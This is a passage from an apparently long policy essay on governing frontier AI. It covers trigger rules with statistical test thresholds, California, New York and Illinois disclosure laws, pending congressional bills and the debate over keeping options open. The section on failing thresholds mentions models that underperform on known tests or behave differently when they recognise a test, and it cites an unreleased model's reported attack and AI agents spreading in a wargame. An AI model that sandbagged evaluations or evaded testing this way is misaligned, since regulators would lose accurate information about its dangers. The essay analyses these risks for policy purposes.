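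The response would then follow a timetable. On day 1 the testers report the result to a named official, and the restriction begins without a further decision. Within a week the essential services get access. On day 60 the testers report how many serious flaws remain and whether other developers have caught up. On day 90 the restriction ends unless the official renews it and publishes the reasons. Anthropic chose to do something similar through Project Glasswing, but a rule would also have applied to a company that wanted to sell its model immediately.

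Where to put the threshold depends partly on chance. A dangerous model might succeed in 30 per cent of attempts on average, and a much weaker one in 2 per cent.

| Rule | Chance of missing the dangerous model | Chance of restricting the weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| **At least 3 successes in 10 attempts** | 38% | Less than 1% |
| **At least 1 success in 10 attempts** | 3% | 18% |
| **At least 6 successes in 40 attempts** | Less than 1% | Less than 1% |

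More attempts make both kinds of error rarer, but they take time and money. If a government can make only ten, it should choose the threshold by how much harm each error would do, as in the two-period model. A needless 90-day delay does fairly little harm, so the low threshold is reasonable. A rule that led to an attack on a rival's data centre would need far stronger evidence.

### When thresholds fail

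Companies could game a threshold by training a model to do badly on the known test, or by releasing it just before a rule takes effect. A hostile government can also use a published threshold to judge how far it can go without provoking a response. Testers can keep some tasks secret and change them often, and real incidents as well as test scores can trigger the rule. These measures don't fully solve the problem, since a model may recognise a test and behave differently.

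A danger can also develop without crossing the threshold. Winter and Bullock give the example of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the underlying model. That figure leaves out earlier research, but training cost was still quickly becoming a worse measure of what a model could do. Changing the bill's threshold would have required a new law. Winter and Bullock would let a regulator update such definitions, although they accept that voters have less control over regulators than over legislators.

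A rule tied to a model's release can miss a danger that appears earlier. OpenAI had not yet released the model that attacked Hugging Face in 2026. Governments could require tests at set points during development, and could require safeguards when a developer cannot rule out a danger. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025 for this reason. It had not established that the model could substantially help people make weapons of mass destruction, but it could not rule this out.

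The hardest problem is that leaders may abandon the commitment when the time comes. In 2012 President Obama warned that the use of chemical weapons in Syria would change his view on using force. A year later a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Obama prepared to strike, asked Congress for its approval, found little support and accepted a deal for Syria to give up its declared stockpile. His threat helped bring about the deal, but most people had understood him to promise a military response.

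Companies face similar pressure. Anthropic promised in 2023 to stop training more powerful models if it could not make them adequately safe. It weakened the promise in February 2026, arguing that stopping alone would do little good while competitors carried on. A government can ease that pressure by setting binding rules for all the companies in its territory, but it cannot bind foreign ones.

A small, temporary measure is easier to keep to than a war or a permanent halt. The European players' position shows another weakness, because acting against FlowGPT meant admitting that their government had backed the wrong company. An official outside the department that funded the developer would have less reason to ignore the problem. A legislature can still repeal any rule it makes. A trigger rule makes backing down more visible and embarrassing, but that may not be enough in a serious crisis.

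### What radical optionality involves

Trigger rules need people who can run the tests and the legal power to act on the results. Winter and Bullock's radical optionality would build this kind of capacity. Their case assumes that AI could transform society within ten years, that nobody knows how, and that governments will eventually have to oversee it. It also depends on new institutions taking a long time to build, since otherwise a government could wait.

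Winter and Bullock put information first in their list of measures. They distinguish transparency, where a company publishes information for everyone, from reporting, where it tells only the government. Transparency lets outside researchers check the information, while reporting lets a company share details that would help a thief or a competitor if published. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule for frontier models, which Winter and Bullock estimate would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The government abandoned the rule after Trump revoked the order behind it.

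They would then add independent audits, protection for employees who report dangers, and government standards for guarding model weights against theft. They also suggest a reserve corps of private experts whom the government could call on in an emergency. Several of these proposals would provide what RAND's players found missing.

Critics can object that officials with more power to regulate will find reasons to use it. Winter and Bullock answer that most of their measures give officials knowledge rather than power, and that elected politicians can supervise the rest. They left out wider emergency powers because a government could abuse them, and cite the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as a warning. Leaving them out makes the plan safer but less useful in the crises where speed matters most.

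Bullock (2026) concedes that people who want strict rules now will think the plan does not go far enough, but argues that they should still prefer it to the status quo. A reader replied that the Supreme Court had just ended the Federal Trade Commission's political independence, which would make it harder to build an expert staff there. If every new president can replace an agency's leaders, a government may lose expertise as quickly as it gained it.

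### What companies must tell the states

Three American states have adopted part of this programme. California's law is in force, and the laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the beginning of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). All three apply mainly to the largest developers.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | What large developers have to disclose | When |
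|---|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** | In force since January 2026 | Their safety framework, to the public, and serious incidents, to the state | Incidents within 15 days |
| **New York, RAISE Act** | Starts on 1 January 2027; registration has opened | Their safety framework, to the public, and serious incidents, to the state | Incidents within 72 hours |
| **Illinois, SB 315** | Signed in July 2026; starts at the beginning of 2027 | Much the same, with an independent audit as well | Audits every year from 2028 |

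A safety framework is the company's own account of how it tests for dangers and what it will do about them. Officials can later hold the company to that account. Officials learn from an incident report that something has already gone wrong.

The reporting deadline could matter a great deal. In Robot Insurgency, the AI agents spread around the world in a week. A report after 15 days would have arrived too late for both of the players' meetings, while one after 72 hours would have arrived before the second. California shortens its deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but the company must first recognise that risk, and early in an incident nobody may know about it.

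California also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which could reveal a danger before a model is released. Employees can also report dangers, but Winter and Bullock point out that SB 53's special protection for them covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage such risks. An engineer who discovered a problem by accident might have to rely on more general laws, which mainly protect people who report illegal conduct.

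Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits of these developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it described. But the audits begin only in 2028. Each will mostly cover the previous year, so they will be better for judging whether a company keeps its word than for warning of a new danger.

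None of this amounts to a national warning system. The reports go to state governments, which Winter and Bullock think generally lack the capacity to protect and analyse detailed secrets. The federal government would have to respond to a foreign attack, but in late 2026 it still relied mainly on companies' voluntary promises under the White House accord.

### What Congress would let the government do

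Three proposals in Congress would give federal officials more knowledge and more power. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, describes them as of 4 December, when none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones and leave stronger state laws in place.

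| Proposal | Main sponsor | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act** | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| **MONITOR Act** | Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| **SAFE AI Act** | A discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm to outsiders, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

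The FRONTIER Act would leave officials the most discretion. They could respond to a danger legislators had not foreseen, but companies would find it harder to predict what officials would object to.

Schiff's bill would do the most to fix the timing of decisions on releases. The government would have to decide while the developer still controlled every copy, which matters most for open-weight models. But an official who approves a dangerous model will get the blame, whereas few people will notice the benefits lost by refusing a safe one. That could make the official as cautious as the ones Kissinger described, though caution would now mean blocking a release rather than doing nothing.

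Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators inside the companies might learn of a danger months before release, and could monitor models that a company never sells. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful without requiring officials to predict the harm, but courts can award damages only after the harm occurs, and no company could pay for the damage caused by a war.

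Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028. By then, on the AI Futures Project's forecast, AI would probably have replaced the best human AI researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute panel's median date for its own milestone would still be about two decades away. Eighteen months is quick for a new regulator, which needs time to hire staff and write rules. But Congress could let the evaluators start work as soon as the law passed and leave the more complicated duties until later.

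Passing any of the three could take much longer than that. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and members will have to introduce them again. Winter and Bullock note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, and they use the figure to argue against cancelling state laws before a federal law exists to replace them. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The ban would have removed the existing rules without replacing them.

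### When keeping options open becomes an excuse

Opponents of regulation also appeal to the value of waiting. Rinehart (2025) uses finance theory in *The Value of Waiting* to argue against passing AI bills. He accepts that technology moves faster than government, but thinks the best response is often to wait and see where problems arise. A company that wants no rules can therefore sincerely praise flexibility, and a minister can describe years of inaction as keeping options open.

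Nixon and Kissinger did something similar with MIRV. They kept the option to continue testing, and by testing they lost the option of a simple test ban.

Mackenzie Arnold, the director of US policy at Winter and Bullock's institute, presents radical optionality as a set of actions and contrasts it with "resolving to do nothing". A government that is preparing will have hired testers, secured its communications and given someone the legal power to act. The United States had done little of this by late 2026, so it had gained little from delaying. Its main AI testing body received about a tenth as much money as Britain's.

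Spending more money would answer only part of the criticism. Another reader of Bullock's article said the harder problem is deciding when to use the powers a government has built up. Officials who have good information and no deadline can always ask for a little more information. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) calls for governments to settle how they will make decisions before AI can carry out serious cyberattacks, even though nobody knows exactly when that will be. A legislature could do this by pairing each new power with a trigger. A law might allow a regulator to delay a release, name the test result that should prompt a delay, and require the regulator to explain itself to Congress within 30 days if it sees that result and does not act.
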